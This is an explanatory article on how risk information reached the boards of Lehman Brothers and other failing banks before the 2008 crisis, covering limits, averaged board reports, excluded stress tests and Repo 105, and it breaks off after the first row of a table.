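# What the boards of failing banks were told before the 2008 financial crisis

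## How risk information reaches a bank's board

Every large bank has a board of directors, usually ten to twenty people elected by the shareholders to oversee the firm. Some are executives of the bank. The rest are non-executive directors (called outside directors in the United States), who do not work in its management and come in for meetings. After several of the world's largest banks failed or needed rescue in 2008, courts, regulators and governments investigated what the directors had known. The board papers, internal emails and testimony they obtained make it possible to compare what staff knew with what directors were told. The record is unusually full for Lehman Brothers in New York, UBS in Switzerland, and HBOS and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in Britain.

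The crisis began with American "subprime" mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit, which lenders made in large numbers in the years up to 2006. Banks bundled these loans into securities, then bundled many of the securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool debts and are sold in layers. The lowest layer takes losses first. The top layer, called the super-senior position, seemed almost free of risk, and some banks kept it. Then house prices fell and borrowers defaulted. Subprime securities were the main source of losses up to the end of 2007 at the eleven big firms covered by the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a report by regulators from five countries. The regulators found that some of these firms had kept super-senior positions far larger than their understanding of the risks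 could justify. Lenders grew wary of any bank that might hold such investments. Bear Stearns, a New York investment bank, sold itself to JPMorgan in March 2008. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and within five weeks the British and Swiss governments had committed public money to RBS, HBOS and UBS.

### What directors decide, and how little they see

A bank's directors approve its strategy, decide how much risk it may take in total, appoint and pay the chief executive, and make sure that the risk staff and the auditors can work without pressure from the traders. Executives decide nearly everything else. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021) describes a similar division: directors settle the amount and kinds of risk, and the risk staff turn that decision into detailed limits. On paper, Lehman's practice before the crisis was similar.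 According to *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), based on an investigation for the bankruptcy court, Lehman's directors reviewed the annual financial plan in January 2007 and January 2008, and each plan came with a proposed ceiling on the firm's total risk for the year.

A large bank's board typically meets between six and twelve times a year. A few days before each meeting, directors receive the board pack, a set of papers that can run to hundreds of pages. In an Indian newspaper column, *Bank boards need better processes, not just RBI governance rules*, Ram Mohan (2026) estimated that Indian bank boards had about 50 items per meeting that they merely had to "note". At two or three minutes each, these took at least an hour and a half, during which directors caught up on their email. His figures are rough and describe Indian banks in the 2020s, not American banks in 2007,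 but a long compulsory agenda takes up meeting time on any board. Regulators have added to boards' work. In the Federal Reserve's *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017), officials counted more than 170 separate expectations of boards in 27 of their own letters.

Officials also wrote there that boards are "inherently disadvantaged given their dependence on senior management" for information. A non-executive director has no staff and no login to the risk system, and the employees who could explain a position to him ultimately report to the chief executive. At Lehman the chief executive, Richard Fuld, also chaired the board. Directors can also learn from auditors, regulators, the financial press and more junior employees. The Federal Reserve now encourages them to use such sources, including staff below the chief executive's immediate circle. But a director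 has to suspect a problem before he knows whom to ask, and his suspicions come largely from management information, the figures and reports that staff prepare so that executives and directors can oversee the firm.

### Exposure, value at risk, limits and stress tests

A hypothetical bank's mortgage desk, a team of traders, owns $10 billion of securities that depend on home loans. The desk has bought protection on $9 billion of them from an insurer, which promises to pay if they lose value. The desk's gross exposure, its risk before subtracting the protection, is $10 billion, and its net exposure is $1 billion. Both figures are accurate, but the net figure assumes the insurer can pay. An insurer that has sold the same protection to a dozen banks may be unable to pay any of them if they all claim in the same year.

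Value at risk (VaR) uses recent market data to estimate the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a short period. For internal use, Lehman's staff calculated it over one day at 95% confidence. If the mortgage desk's VaR on that basis is $6 million, the desk should lose less than $6 million on 19 trading days out of 20. VaR doesn't show how large the loss might be on the twentieth day, which could be $7 million or $700 million. For regulators, Lehman used 99% confidence, or 99 days in 100, which gives a figure about 40% higher for the same positions if daily results follow a bell curve. VaR also works badly for securities that seldom trade. If the recorded price of a super-senior position has barely moved for two years, its VaR is close to zero, however large the holding.

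A limit is a ceiling that someone in authority sets on a measure. If the mortgage desk's VaR limit is $5 million and its VaR is $6 million, the desk has an excess that someone must act on or excuse. Lehman's most important limit was its risk appetite limit, which applied to a broader measure than VaR. It set the amount of money the firm was prepared to lose in a year through market moves, defaults by trading partners and sudden events. Risk appetite usage was the amount of that combined risk the firm was running on a given day.

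A stress test estimates what a firm would lose in a specific severe event. Suppose a housing slump cuts the value of the mortgage desk's securities by a fifth. The desk loses $2 billion, or $200 million if the insurer pays in full, compared with a VaR of $6 million. Lehman ran 13 or 14 stress scenarios, including repeats of the 1987 stock market crash and the 1998 Russian crisis. Valukas found that the firm set no maximum acceptable loss for these tests.

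### One number on its way up

Risk information starts on the trading floor, where traders enter the position in the bank's systems and propose a price if no market price exists. They can also report the $10 billion position as $1 billion from the first day by subtracting the insurance. Risk staff are responsible for checking the traders' work. Lehman had about 450 risk staff by 2008, some of whom sat on the trading floors beside the teams they covered, and a separate group reviewed the pricing models. Risk staff also decide how many months of price history go into the VaR and whether to leave out a position that fits the model badly. Risk posts can also be vacant, as at Lehman, which had no global head of market risk at any point in 2007 or 2008.

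Next, the division combines the mortgage desk's VaR with that of its other desks. Suppose it has one other desk, which trades government bonds with a VaR of $3 million and a limit of $5 million. The division's VaR is less than the $9 million total of the mortgage desk's $6 million and the bond desk's $3 million, because the two desks will seldom have their worst days together. If their results are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the combined figure is √(6² + 3²), or about $6.7 million. The method is statistically sound, but it fails in a panic, when everything falls at once and the combined figure moves back towards $9 million.

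The head of the division can also bring the mortgage desk back within its limit by raising that limit. Valukas reported that Lehman's written limit policy let a division head move limits between business lines on the advice of the market risk staff, as long as the division stayed within its own limit. In the invented bank, he shifts $1 million of limit from government bonds to mortgages. This raises the mortgage desk's limit to $6 million, equal to its VaR, even though nobody has sold any bonds. Lehman's chief risk officer (CRO), who ran the risk staff, could also waive the limit temporarily.

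The executive committee, made up of the chief executive and a few senior colleagues, sees risk figures by division and seldom by trading desk. At Lehman, an excess over a whole division's limit went to the division head and the head of risk, who could let it stand for an agreed period, change the limit or cut the risk. Only an excess over the firm-wide limit needed the executive committee's approval, and the policy contained nothing on what the committee should do next. A summary called "Firm-wide Risk Drivers" gave committee members the risk figures and the reasons for the week's changes but left out the limits, so they could not tell from it alone whether the firm was over. The omission probably mattered little to them, since senior managers also received a daily email that compared risk usage with the limit, but a director with only the summary would have lacked that comparison.

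Risk information passes from the executives to the board's risk committee, a handful of directors who meet a few times a year. In 2007 some banks had no such committee and left risk to the audit committee. Management writes the papers and usually drafts the agenda, so it can average a figure or hold it back until a later meeting. Suppose the invented bank's firm-wide VaR limit is $50 million, and VaR ran at $40 million in April and May and $60 million in June. The quarterly average is about $47 million, which is within the limit even though VaR exceeded it in June. If the committee met in early June and next meets in September, management can also wait until then to report the excess.

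The full board may hear from the committee's chair for ten minutes and see one line in a table showing that VaR is within its limit. By this stage, the reports no longer include the $10 billion, the desk's excess or the month of June, although no one has broken a rule or lied.

Valukas found that Lehman's management updated the board at each regular meeting on both the firm's risk appetite usage and its limit. Executives had a new figure every trading day, but the board did not receive the update for December 2007 until January 29, 2008. Some witnesses told Valukas that the executive committee needed the board's approval to change the limit, while others said it only had to inform the board. Management had told rating agencies that the board approved the limit every year, but the written policy did not require this.

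### Filtering, delay and obscuring

A board could not absorb everything a bank knows about its risks, so someone has to shorten the reports it receives. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree common standards, accepts this. In its *Risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2019), supervisors expect more aggregation the higher a report travels, with more written explanation to make up for the lost detail. They allow a bank to leave something out only if it would not have changed the decision. This is the right test, but it is hard to apply in advance because whoever shortens the report has to guess which facts will turn out to matter.

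Information can fail to reach a board in three ways, and the difference between them matters in the later cases. Filtering means leaving something that people lower down know out of a report to the board. For example, the mortgage desk has found no buyer for its securities in six weeks, but the board pack gives their value without mentioning this. Delay means telling the board too late for the information to change a decision. For example, the bank exceeds its limit in June, the directors approve a takeover in July, and they hear of the excess in September. Obscuring means giving the board the information in a form that hides its significance, such as listing the $10 billion on page 140 of the board pack under a product code that only traders use.

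None of these words implies a motive. A tired analyst can filter out as much as a frightened executive, and some banks could not add up their own positions. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* notes that the crisis showed banks' computer systems were inadequate for managing risk across the firm, which is why supervisors issued the reporting standards in 2013. The boundaries between the categories are also not sharp. For example, giving the board only the net exposure filters out the gross figure, while putting the gross figure in an appendix obscures it.

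It is also possible that directors received sound information in good time, understood it and liked the strategy, which had been making money for years. Outsiders can distinguish such a board from an uninformed one only through board papers and testimony, and the people who collected that evidence had interests of their own.

### Who wrote the record

Valukas, a lawyer, had no bank or agency to defend. He tied nearly every sentence to a numbered document or a dated interview, so his report is the easiest of these to check. But he was looking for grounds for lawsuits. He tested whether a "colorable claim" existed, meaning one with enough credible evidence for a court to find in its favour, and conduct can be poor without meeting that test. Lehman, for instance, dropped its description of risk appetite from its public filings, beginning with the annual report for 2007. Valukas found no colorable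 claim that this made the report misleading, because Lehman had never disclosed its limits. The episode also shows why an email from the time is much better evidence than an interview two years later. Four former employees could not recall who had decided to drop the description, and a fifth named a colleague, who could not recall it either.

In 2008, UBS gave its shareholders its own account of how it had lost so much on subprime securities. A bank has better access than any outsider to its own files and to the people who understand them. But the people who approve the account may include those whose conduct is in question, and the bank decides what to publish knowing it may be sued. Its admissions are fairly good evidence, since a bank has little reason to invent failings. Its explanation of who or what was to blame is weaker evidence, because it is easier for a bank to blame a faulty process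 or a departed manager than its sitting board.

Regulators can demand documents and compare one bank with another, but they also have an interest in defending their own past supervision. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised both RBS and HBOS before they failed, and the later official reports on the two banks came from the FSA and the agencies that replaced it. The Senior Supervisors Group had the same problem, because one of its members, Matthew Eichner, led the American team that monitored risk management at Lehman. In his covering letter, the group's chairman, William Rutledge, acknowledged that the regulators had relied mainly on discussions with the firms and had finished their work while the turmoil continued. Lehman went bankrupt six months later.

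Governments also commissioned reviews, chiefly to decide what to change. In February 2009, Britain's prime minister asked David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to examine bank governance. *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (Walker, 2009) drew on more than 180 written submissions and on conversations with bank chairmen, executives and non-executive directors, some of whom had an obvious stake in its conclusions. Walker's two assistants were on loan from the FSA and the Treasury, though he called the process independent and the conclusions his own. He also wrote that he did not aim to weigh the different causes of the crisis. His report is therefore better evidence of what experienced people thought was wrong with bank boards than of what information any particular board received.

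## Lehman Brothers: the exceeded risk limits

Until 2006, Lehman bought loans and securities mainly to sell them on to investors, which its officers called the "moving" business. That year the chief executive, Richard Fuld, and a few close colleagues decided that Lehman would also go into "storage", making investments with its own money and keeping them. Fuld thought rival banks were earning good profits this way and Lehman was missing out. The money went into commercial property, private companies and leveraged loans, which pay for corporate takeovers and leave the borrower deep in debt. All of these are hard to sell in a bad market, and Lehman had little capital to absorb losses while it looked for buyers. Valukas cites a Lehman measure of its less liquid assets that doubled from $86.9 billion in late 2006 to $174.6 billion in early 2008.

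In January 2007 the directors heard that Lehman planned to expand these investments and that its risk appetite limit was going up sharply. They backed the plan, agreeing with the executives that Lehman had to take more risk to compete. The directors therefore knew the strategy, but it is much less clear that they could tell how far the firm had exceeded its own limits while there was still time to act.

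### A limit that kept rising

Lehman's risk appetite limit combined market risk and credit risk, which other investment banks managed separately. The firm set the limit at the largest loss that would still leave an acceptable profit for the year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, examined the system in 2005, when Lehman applied to come under its supervision as a group. The SEC's *Lehman Brothers Consolidated Supervised Entity Market and Credit Risk Review* called the firm's risk management "robust", given the risks that Lehman was running at the time, but a year later the firm set out to take much larger risks.

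According to *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), testimony to a committee of Congress, Lehman had assured the SEC in writing that its firm-wide limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". Lehman's staff were still giving that assurance in July 2007, when a senior risk manager, Jeffrey Goodman, told SEC officials at a meeting that value at risk was more of a speed bump and that the risk appetite limit was the true, hard limit. The chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, then joined the meeting and said virtually the same thing.

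People inside the firm understood the limit differently. One executive told Valukas that the only permissible response to a breach was to cut risk at once. Most of the others said that senior managers could also grant a temporary reprieve or raise the limit. Senior managers raised it three times in little more than a year.

The first rise, at the end of 2006, took the limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion for the 2007 financial year, an increase of 43%. Antoncic had argued for $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion. Her proposal was in line with a growth plan presented in March 2006 by David Goldfarb, then the executive in charge of strategic partnerships, principal investing and risk. Under that plan, risk appetite would rise by 15% a year, which would have taken the limit to about $2.65 billion. The $3.3 billion was apparently a compromise between Antoncic and other senior managers, some of whom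 had presumably wanted more.

Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit. Under the 2006 method, the 2007 limit would have been several hundred million dollars lower, and considerably closer to what Antoncic wanted. A change like this makes it hard for directors to compare one year with the next, because part of the increase comes from the new formula and part from a decision to take more risk. But Valukas's source for the change is a presentation that the board's finance and risk committee received in January 2007, so those directors apparently had the material to work it out.

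Management raised the limit to $3.5 billion in September 2007, and then to $4.0 billion in the 2008 plan that went to the board in January. Lehman had already exceeded the old limit before each increase. A firm with more capital can reasonably raise its limit, but directors learn very little from a limit that rises whenever the firm exceeds it, even if every report on it is accurate. Valukas told Congress that managers had adjusted the limits to suit their business goals when they should have made business decisions that fit the limits.

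### Archstone

On May 29, 2007, Lehman and the property company Tishman Speyer announced that they would buy Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 American apartments, for about $22 billion. After bringing in two other banks to share the financing, Lehman agreed to lend up to $8.5 billion, make a permanent investment of $250 million and put in about $2.3 billion of "bridge equity". Bridge equity is an ownership stake that a bank buys so that a deal can go through and plans to resell quickly. Lehman planned to sell half of its stake within three weeks of the purchase closing and the rest within six months. If it found no buyers, it would be left owning the apartments as their value fell.

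The executive committee considered the deal several times and insisted that Lehman find a partner. The risk staff said they had minimal input. Valukas found no sign that anyone had systematically calculated in advance how the commitment would affect the firm's risk appetite usage, though a stake of this size was bound to take Lehman over its limit. Three weeks before the announcement, Goodman reported that Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer, had "significant concerns" about the size of the property book and how much of the firm's equity such deals were tying up.

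Yet Lehman did not include the bridge equity in its daily risk figures until August 13, eleven weeks after the announcement. The purchase did not close until October 5, but Lehman had been exposed to a fall in property prices since May, when it promised to buy at a fixed price. Prices did fall over the summer, and Lehman could avoid the loss only if the buyers walked away and paid a fee that an outside analyst put at $1.5 billion. Valukas concluded that prompt inclusion would have shown immediately that Lehman was over its limit. When Goodman and Antoncic assured the SEC in July that the limit was hard, the firm's usage figure still excluded its largest single investment.

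### Three meetings and three averages

Lehman's board met on June 19, September 11 and October 15. At each meeting the directors received an average of the firm's risk appetite usage, although the firm calculated that usage daily.

| Board meeting, 2007 | Average given to directors | Usage that day | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 | $2.6 billion (March to May) | Almost $3.3 billion, without Archstone | $3.3 billion |
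| September 11 | August average, within the limit | $97 million over the limit | Raised from $3.3 billion to $3.5 billion that month |
| October 15 | $3.7 billion | $4.269 billion | $3.5 billion |

In June, O'Meara reported that usage had averaged $2.6 billion in the quarter that ended in May. Directors would naturally have concluded that Lehman had $700 million to spare, but it had almost nothing to spare even before counting Archstone. The average was correct, but if usage rises steadily over a quarter, its average equals the figure at the midpoint, here mid-April. The directors were in effect looking at a number two months old, and usage had grown by about 25% since then. They discussed Archstone at this meeting and talked at length about the increase in risk, but no one told them that the two together put the firm over its limit.

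Another problem with the September figure was that it averaged usage over August 2007, and Archstone was missing from the risk figures for the first eight of that month's 23 working days. A hypothetical firm with a limit of 100 might have usage of 90 for eight days, then 104 for fifteen days after adding a large investment. Its average for the month would be just over 99, even though it had been over its limit for three weeks and still was. On September 11, Lehman's directors heard that usage was within the limit. That was true of August's average, but usage on the day of the meeting was $97 million above the limit.

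The directors first heard of a breach on October 15, when Lehman had been over its limit for more than four months. Usage that day was $4.269 billion, $769 million over the new limit of $3.5 billion. O'Meara reported an average of $3.7 billion, which suggested an excess of only $200 million. He had also had the limit removed from the chart where directors normally saw it next to usage. Directors therefore had to remember the limit to calculate the excess, and their answer would have been too low because the average was out of date. The SEC's staff learned that month that Lehman was more than 20% over its limit, while the average reported to the directors implied about 6%.

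Management normally reported averages to the board, so the June figure may have flattered the firm only by accident. The October chart is harder to excuse, because O'Meara changed the usual format at the first meeting where it would have shown a breach. The directors heard about the breach that day, but the change made its size much harder to see. The board's reports in these months had all three faults described earlier. Management filtered out Archstone's effect on the limit in June, delayed news of the breach until October, and obscured its size when the news came.

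The delay mattered because in September the board could still have asked about withdrawing from the Archstone purchase. Lehman completed the purchase ten days before the October 15 meeting. In July, a Citigroup analyst had suggested in a published report that the buyers might do better to pay the fee and walk away. Lehman's executives read the report but never seriously considered withdrawing. They might well have been right, and directors who had just endorsed more risk might have agreed with them.

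### The stress tests

Lehman's risk appetite limit covered its property investments, although some were added to the figures late, but its stress tests left them out. When Lehman began stress testing in about 2005, it applied the scenarios only to assets it could trade, such as shares and bonds. Its staff reasoned that a test of sudden market moves made little sense for an office building or a stake in a private company, which have no daily price. Lehman had few such investments then, so the omission did little harm, and the SEC knew about it.

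By 2007 these investments were central to the firm's strategy. Risk managers several times discussed including them in the tests, and a draft internal audit in February 2007 advised Lehman to address the main risks in its portfolio, including the risk that it could not sell its assets. Management took no significant step until 2008. Until late 2007 the tests also left out leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet paid out, though this omission was apparently a mistake.

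In mid-2008 the risk staff finally ran trial tests that included the investments left out of Lehman's regular monthly tests. One trial showed a loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from property and private equity. Another showed a loss of $13.4 billion, of which $10.9 billion came from the previously excluded investments. In both cases, these investments accounted for about four-fifths of the loss. None of the results Lehman had shared with the SEC had reached $4 billion. According to Valukas, nobody showed the trial results to senior management or the board.

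Nobody had calculated these losses in 2007, so nobody could have reported them to directors. Staff did know that the tests were incomplete, and they could have quickly measured parts of what was missing if asked. Roger Nagioff, who took over Lehman's bond and property business that May, wanted to persuade Fuld that the firm had made too many leveraged loans, so he had a stress test run. It showed a possible loss of $3.2 billion. He took the result to Fuld on May 31, and Fuld was surprised and concerned. If the chief executive had not seen such a number before, the directors very probably had not either.

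Papers for the board's finance and risk committee in September 2007 described the tests as covering the "trading portfolio". This was accurate, but only a reader who already knew how Lehman classified its property would have understood what it left out. On January 29, 2008, the committee received a presentation with a slide that listed "real estate owned and private equity" as excluded. That single line in a long presentation informed the directors in the legal sense, but two years later none of those Valukas asked about it recalled noticing the change or hearing an executive point it out. Valukas cites O'Meara's interview as evidence to the contrary.

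Several directors said the exclusions from the stress tests would not have troubled them. Henry Kaufman, who chaired the committee and had been a managing director of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, was not concerned by them. Jerry Grundhofer thought they looked reasonable and found it hard to believe that Lehman's tests fell short of the usual standard. Christopher Gent did not find stress tests helpful in general. John Macomber said he would have wanted to know if the exclusion was material. Valukas told Congress that the tests were at best meaningless and at worst "affirmatively misleading", because they gave false comfort. He thought proper tests might have led managers and directors to act more decisively. The directors' answers give some reason to doubt this, though Kaufman and Grundhofer were commenting on a gap in the method, which is easier to dismiss than a loss of $10.9 billion.

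### Loans above the single-transaction limit

Lehman also had a single-transaction limit, meant to stop any one deal from doing too much damage. For each leveraged loan, it set a maximum of $3.6 billion on the size of the loan and $250 million on the amount Lehman stood to lose. Lehman had agreed with the credit rating agencies to adopt such a limit, and it told outsiders that it would make exceptions only in "rare circumstances".

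Because the ceilings depended partly on Lehman's capital, they were lower than those of its larger competitors, and the firm kept missing out on big deals. In late 2006 management decided to stop enforcing the ceilings. Antoncic objected, as did Alex Kirk, who had primary responsibility for the loans. Fuld, the firm's president Joseph Gregory, and the head of investment banking Hugh McGee overruled them.

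By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded its $250 million loss ceiling, some by a factor of six. Five deals exceeded its ceiling on size. Managers later proposed raising the loss ceiling to $400 million and the size ceiling to $4.5 billion, but nine deals would still have exceeded the loss ceiling and four the size ceiling. On 24 of its largest loans, Lehman had promised roughly $10 billion more than the limit would have allowed. This figure probably understates the excess, because Lehman counted only what it expected to pay out, not everything it had promised.

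Lehman also eventually exceeded its concentration limits, which cap the risk in one line of business, by 70% in commercial property and by 100% in leveraged loans. In April 2007 Kentaro Umezaki, the head of strategy for the bond business, emailed O'Meara and others to ask whether Lehman actually had a limit on its takeover lending. He complained that traders put revenue first because they had heard nothing else from senior management in public. Mark Walsh, who ran the property group, told Valukas that he had been instructed to double the group's risk.

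In July, after two Bear Stearns funds had collapsed and investors had stopped buying loans, some executives began to worry about finding the cash to meet all of Lehman's commitments. Ian Lowitt, the co-chief administrative officer, wrote to O'Meara, "In case we ever forget; this is why one has concentration limits", and added, "Markets do seize up."

The board did not know that management had set aside the single-transaction limit, and Valukas found no evidence that anyone had told the directors before 2008 that the limit existed. Legally this helped the executives, who could not have misled the board about a control they had never mentioned. For the directors it was worse than a late report, because they could not ask about breaches of a limit they had never heard of. Kaufman and Macomber told Valukas that they would have wanted to know about significant excesses over concentration limits.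 A presentation to the board did list single-transaction limits among the firm's controls in April 2008, long after the loans in question were on the books.

### The presentation on mortgages

In March 2007 the board asked few questions about takeover loans, but it received a full presentation on mortgages. Lehman owned two home lenders. BNC made subprime loans, while Aurora specialised in "Alt-A" loans, for people with good credit records who could not supply the usual documents. Since late 2006 Lehman had been tightening its subprime lending, but Aurora was still growing and its newer loans were getting worse. Dimitrios Kritikos, the risk analyst who followed both lenders, wrote on January 31 that over four months Aurora had made its "riskiest loans ever", with every month riskier than the last. Some of his colleagues had started calling these loans "Alt-B" to distinguish them from ordinary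 Alt-A.

Three executives presented the mortgage business to the board on March 20. While they were preparing, one of them, Lana Franks Harber, emailed a colleague that the board was "not sophisticated around subprime market" and that Gregory did not want too much detail. She wrote that he wanted them to talk candidly about the risks, but also to be optimistic and stress the opportunities.

The directors heard that seven of the twenty largest subprime lenders had failed or sold themselves to stronger firms, and that the business had become much less profitable. But management told them that Lehman could gain ground while its rivals retreated, and that the trouble would not spread far into other markets. A draft slide on "Alt-A/Alt-B Mortgages" became "Prime/Alt-A Mortgages" in the final version, and both versions carried the comment that credit performance was "not problematic".

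The presenters explained that their subject was subprime lending, which did not include Aurora's loans. Kritikos, who had raised the alarm, agreed that it was proper to leave those loans out, since Aurora's riskier borrowers had an average credit score of 691 and Lehman counted only scores below 620 as subprime. This reasonably explains why the presenters did not cover Aurora in full. It does not really explain the slide, which contained a reassuring assessment of Aurora's kind of loan for the directors that Lehman's own analyst would have questioned.

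### Antoncic and the executives who objected

Antoncic lost most of these arguments. Her colleagues set the firm-wide limit well above her figure, stopped enforcing the single-transaction limit over her objection, and committed the firm to Archstone with little input from her staff. She told Goldfarb and Steven Berkenfeld, who chaired the committee that vetted individual loans, that the firm's leveraged loans were growing too large and that someone had to impose limits. When Berkenfeld answered that he liked all of the deals, she told him that he could like one or another of them, but not all of them at once.

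Before Lehman went bankrupt, press reports said that it had removed Antoncic in 2007 because she opposed its growing holdings of risky investments. They said the same of Michael Gelband, the head of the bond and property business before Nagioff. The evidence is fairly good for Gelband. Several witnesses, including Gregory, told Valukas that Gelband had not been aggressive enough about growth, although Fuld's account differed. Fuld also thought that Gelband's objections to leveraged lending were partly a dispute over profits, since his division carried all the risk on these loans and received half the income. The evidence on Antoncic shows more clearly that her colleagues overruled her than why she lost the job.

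Gelband's departure affected what people were willing to tell Fuld. Kirk believed that Gelband had lost his post partly because he opposed leveraged loans, and Nagioff thought he would get only one chance to persuade Fuld to stop making them. He prepared his case carefully, took it to Fuld on May 31 and then to the executive committee, and persuaded them. The slowdown came in August, and in the meantime Lehman promised another $25.4 billion of loans, partly because the deals were already under negotiation.

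It also mattered who spoke to the directors. In 2005, according to the SEC, the CRO reported to the chief administrative officer, who sat on the executive committee. Valukas told Congress that by 2006 and 2007 the risk staff reported to the head of a business line. He probably meant Goldfarb, whose responsibilities included both risk and the investments that were producing so much of it. Valukas thought the risk staff should have reported directly to senior management and the board. O'Meara presented the risk figures at the June meeting. Had Antoncic presented them, she might not have been blunter, since she had firmly vouched for the limit to the SEC, but the directors would have heard from someone who had wanted a lower one.

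### What the directors said they would have done

There is a strong case that the board knew enough. Every director told Valukas that they had agreed with the growth strategy when Lehman adopted it. The directors received reports on the firm's risks at every meeting. Management told them clearly, and more than once, that it was taking more risk to grow, that the measures of risk were rising as a result, and eventually that the firm had exceeded its limit. It also kept them informed about the trouble in the mortgage and credit markets.

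Valukas also asked the directors about what they had not been told, such as the size and duration of the breaches and the gaps in the stress tests. They generally said that they would have liked to know more if the problems were significant and lasting, but would not necessarily have acted. This suggests that fuller reports would have informed the board better without changing its decisions.

These answers deserve some weight, but they came in 2009, from people who knew the examiner was looking for someone to sue. A director who said the breach would have alarmed him would have had to explain why he never asked for the daily figures. Valukas also asked them to imagine hearing each fact on its own. The board might have reacted to the combination if it had learned in September that the firm was over its limit, that its largest investment had been missing from the figures until August, that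 management had stopped enforcing its limit on single loans, and that the stress tests left out property. It might also not have reacted, because the strategy had been making money until the middle of 2007 and the same executives had profited from buying during earlier slumps.

### Why Valukas found no colorable claim

Valukas considered three possible lawsuits over these events and found no colorable claim in any of them. Lehman was a Delaware corporation, so it was subject to Delaware law, which strongly protects business decisions.

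The first possible claim was that the executives had been careless in overriding the limits. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not hold officers and directors personally liable for decisions that merely turn out badly. A plaintiff has to show gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness or irrationality. The standard is especially hard to meet in banking, because banking consists of taking risks. No law obliged Lehman to follow its own limits, and its executives broke them because they expected the deals to make money. Valukas thought the decisions were unwise but not reckless.

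Valukas then asked whether the executives had failed in their duty to be candid with the board. Under a 2009 Delaware decision about the insurer AIG, insiders commit a fraud on the board when they withhold information because they fear that the independent directors would use it to act against their wishes. Valukas accepted that management had left out the length of the breaches, the abandoned limits and the gaps in the stress tests. But the directors had heard the general story, and he did not consider the reports incomplete enough to have misled them. He added that the limits existed mainly for management's own use, and that day-to-day decisions about risk were the executives' job. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, because Lehman had told both the SEC and the board that the risk appetite limit was a meaningful constraint. If it was, the directors needed to know about a breach that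 lasted four months.

The last possible claim was against the directors, for failing to monitor the firm. Lehman's charter protected them from liability for carelessness, so a plaintiff would have had to show disloyalty or bad faith. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), in which employees of a health-care company were accused of illegally paying doctors for referrals. It allows shareholders to sue directors who fail badly enough in their duty to monitor, although the court called this possibly the hardest kind of claim to win in company law. Most such claims involve employees breaking the law, whereas Lehman's executives had only broken the firm's internal rules.

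*In re Citigroup*, decided in 2009, made it even harder to hold directors liable for business risk. Citigroup's shareholders had sued its directors for failing to see the danger in its subprime investments, and the Delaware court dismissed that part of the case. It reasoned that judges should be especially reluctant to second-guess how much risk a bank takes, because that is the bank's central business decision. Valukas applied the same reasoning to Lehman. Delaware law also lets directors rely on what management tells them, and he found no "red flags" in the reports that would have required Lehman's directors to investigate further.

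That last finding fits poorly with the rest of his account, since the reports contained no red flags partly because of the averages, the missing investment and the limit that O'Meara took off the chart. Valukas concluded that the directors could rely on the reports even though they were incomplete, and that the executives were not liable for the omissions because the reports were complete enough. He may well be right on the law, since courts would be poor judges of how much risk a bank should take. But this means the absence of a claim is no evidence that the directors were well informed. Valukas was willing to accuse executives in other matters, and found colorable claims against Fuld, O'Meara and two others over Repo 105, the practice that made Lehman's balance sheet look smaller at the end of each quarter.

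## Lehman Brothers: balance sheet and liquidity reports

Repo 105 was a variation on the repurchase agreement, or repo, a common way for banks to borrow. In an ordinary repo, a bank gives securities to a lender in return for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later for the same amount plus interest. The securities are collateral, so they stay on the bank's balance sheet, and the bank records its obligation to repay the cash as a debt. Lenders protect themselves by advancing slightly less than the securities are worth, and in 2007 and 2008 the gap was usually about 2%.

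In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. The totals below include a version for shares, Repo 108, which required $108. An American accounting standard let a bank treat a repo as a sale if the bank had given up control of the securities, and Lehman maintained that the larger than usual margin between securities and cash met this test. It therefore removed the bonds from its balance sheet and recorded no debt, even though it had to buy them back within days and kept collecting the interest on them. Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to call these true sales, so it relied on an opinion under English law from the London firm Linklaters and sent American securities to its London subsidiary to do the trades.

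### Repo 105 on a small balance sheet

Valukas illustrated the effect with a simplified version of Lehman that has $800 billion of assets and $27 billion of equity, the shareholders' own money. Net leverage in this example is total assets minus $350 billion of loans that Lehman had made against securities, all divided by equity. The table shows what happens when Lehman raises $50 billion, ignoring the extra 5% of bonds.

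| $ billion | Start | After an ordinary repo | After a Repo 105 | After repaying other debts with the Repo 105 cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 7.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Securities | 350 | 350 | 300 | 300 |
| Other assets | 442.5 | 442.5 | 442.5 | 442.5 |
| Total assets | 800 | 850 | 800 | 750 |
| Recorded debts | 773 | 823 | 773 | 723 |
| Equity | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Net leverage | 16.7 | 18.5 | 16.7 | 14.8 |

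An ordinary repo adds $50 billion of cash and $50 billion of debt. If Lehman uses the cash to repay other debts, its net leverage returns to 16.7. A Repo 105 initially swaps bonds for cash, which leaves leverage unchanged. Leverage falls when Lehman uses that cash to repay other debts, because its recorded debts fall by $50 billion and the new debt is not recorded. Seven to ten days later, after the quarter has ended, Lehman borrows again to buy back the bonds, and its balance sheet returns to $800 billion.

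### The quarter-end figures

Lehman had used Repo 105 since about 2001. In mid-2007 investors and analysts began pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage, and banks that failed to do so risked a lower credit rating. Selling assets would have reduced Lehman's leverage, but its property and takeover loans were hard to sell without heavy losses, and selling them cheaply would have made outsiders doubt the value of everything it kept. In February 2007, Lehman's staff had already argued internally that using more Repo 105 would avoid such losses without hurting the leverage ratio.

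| Quarter end | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
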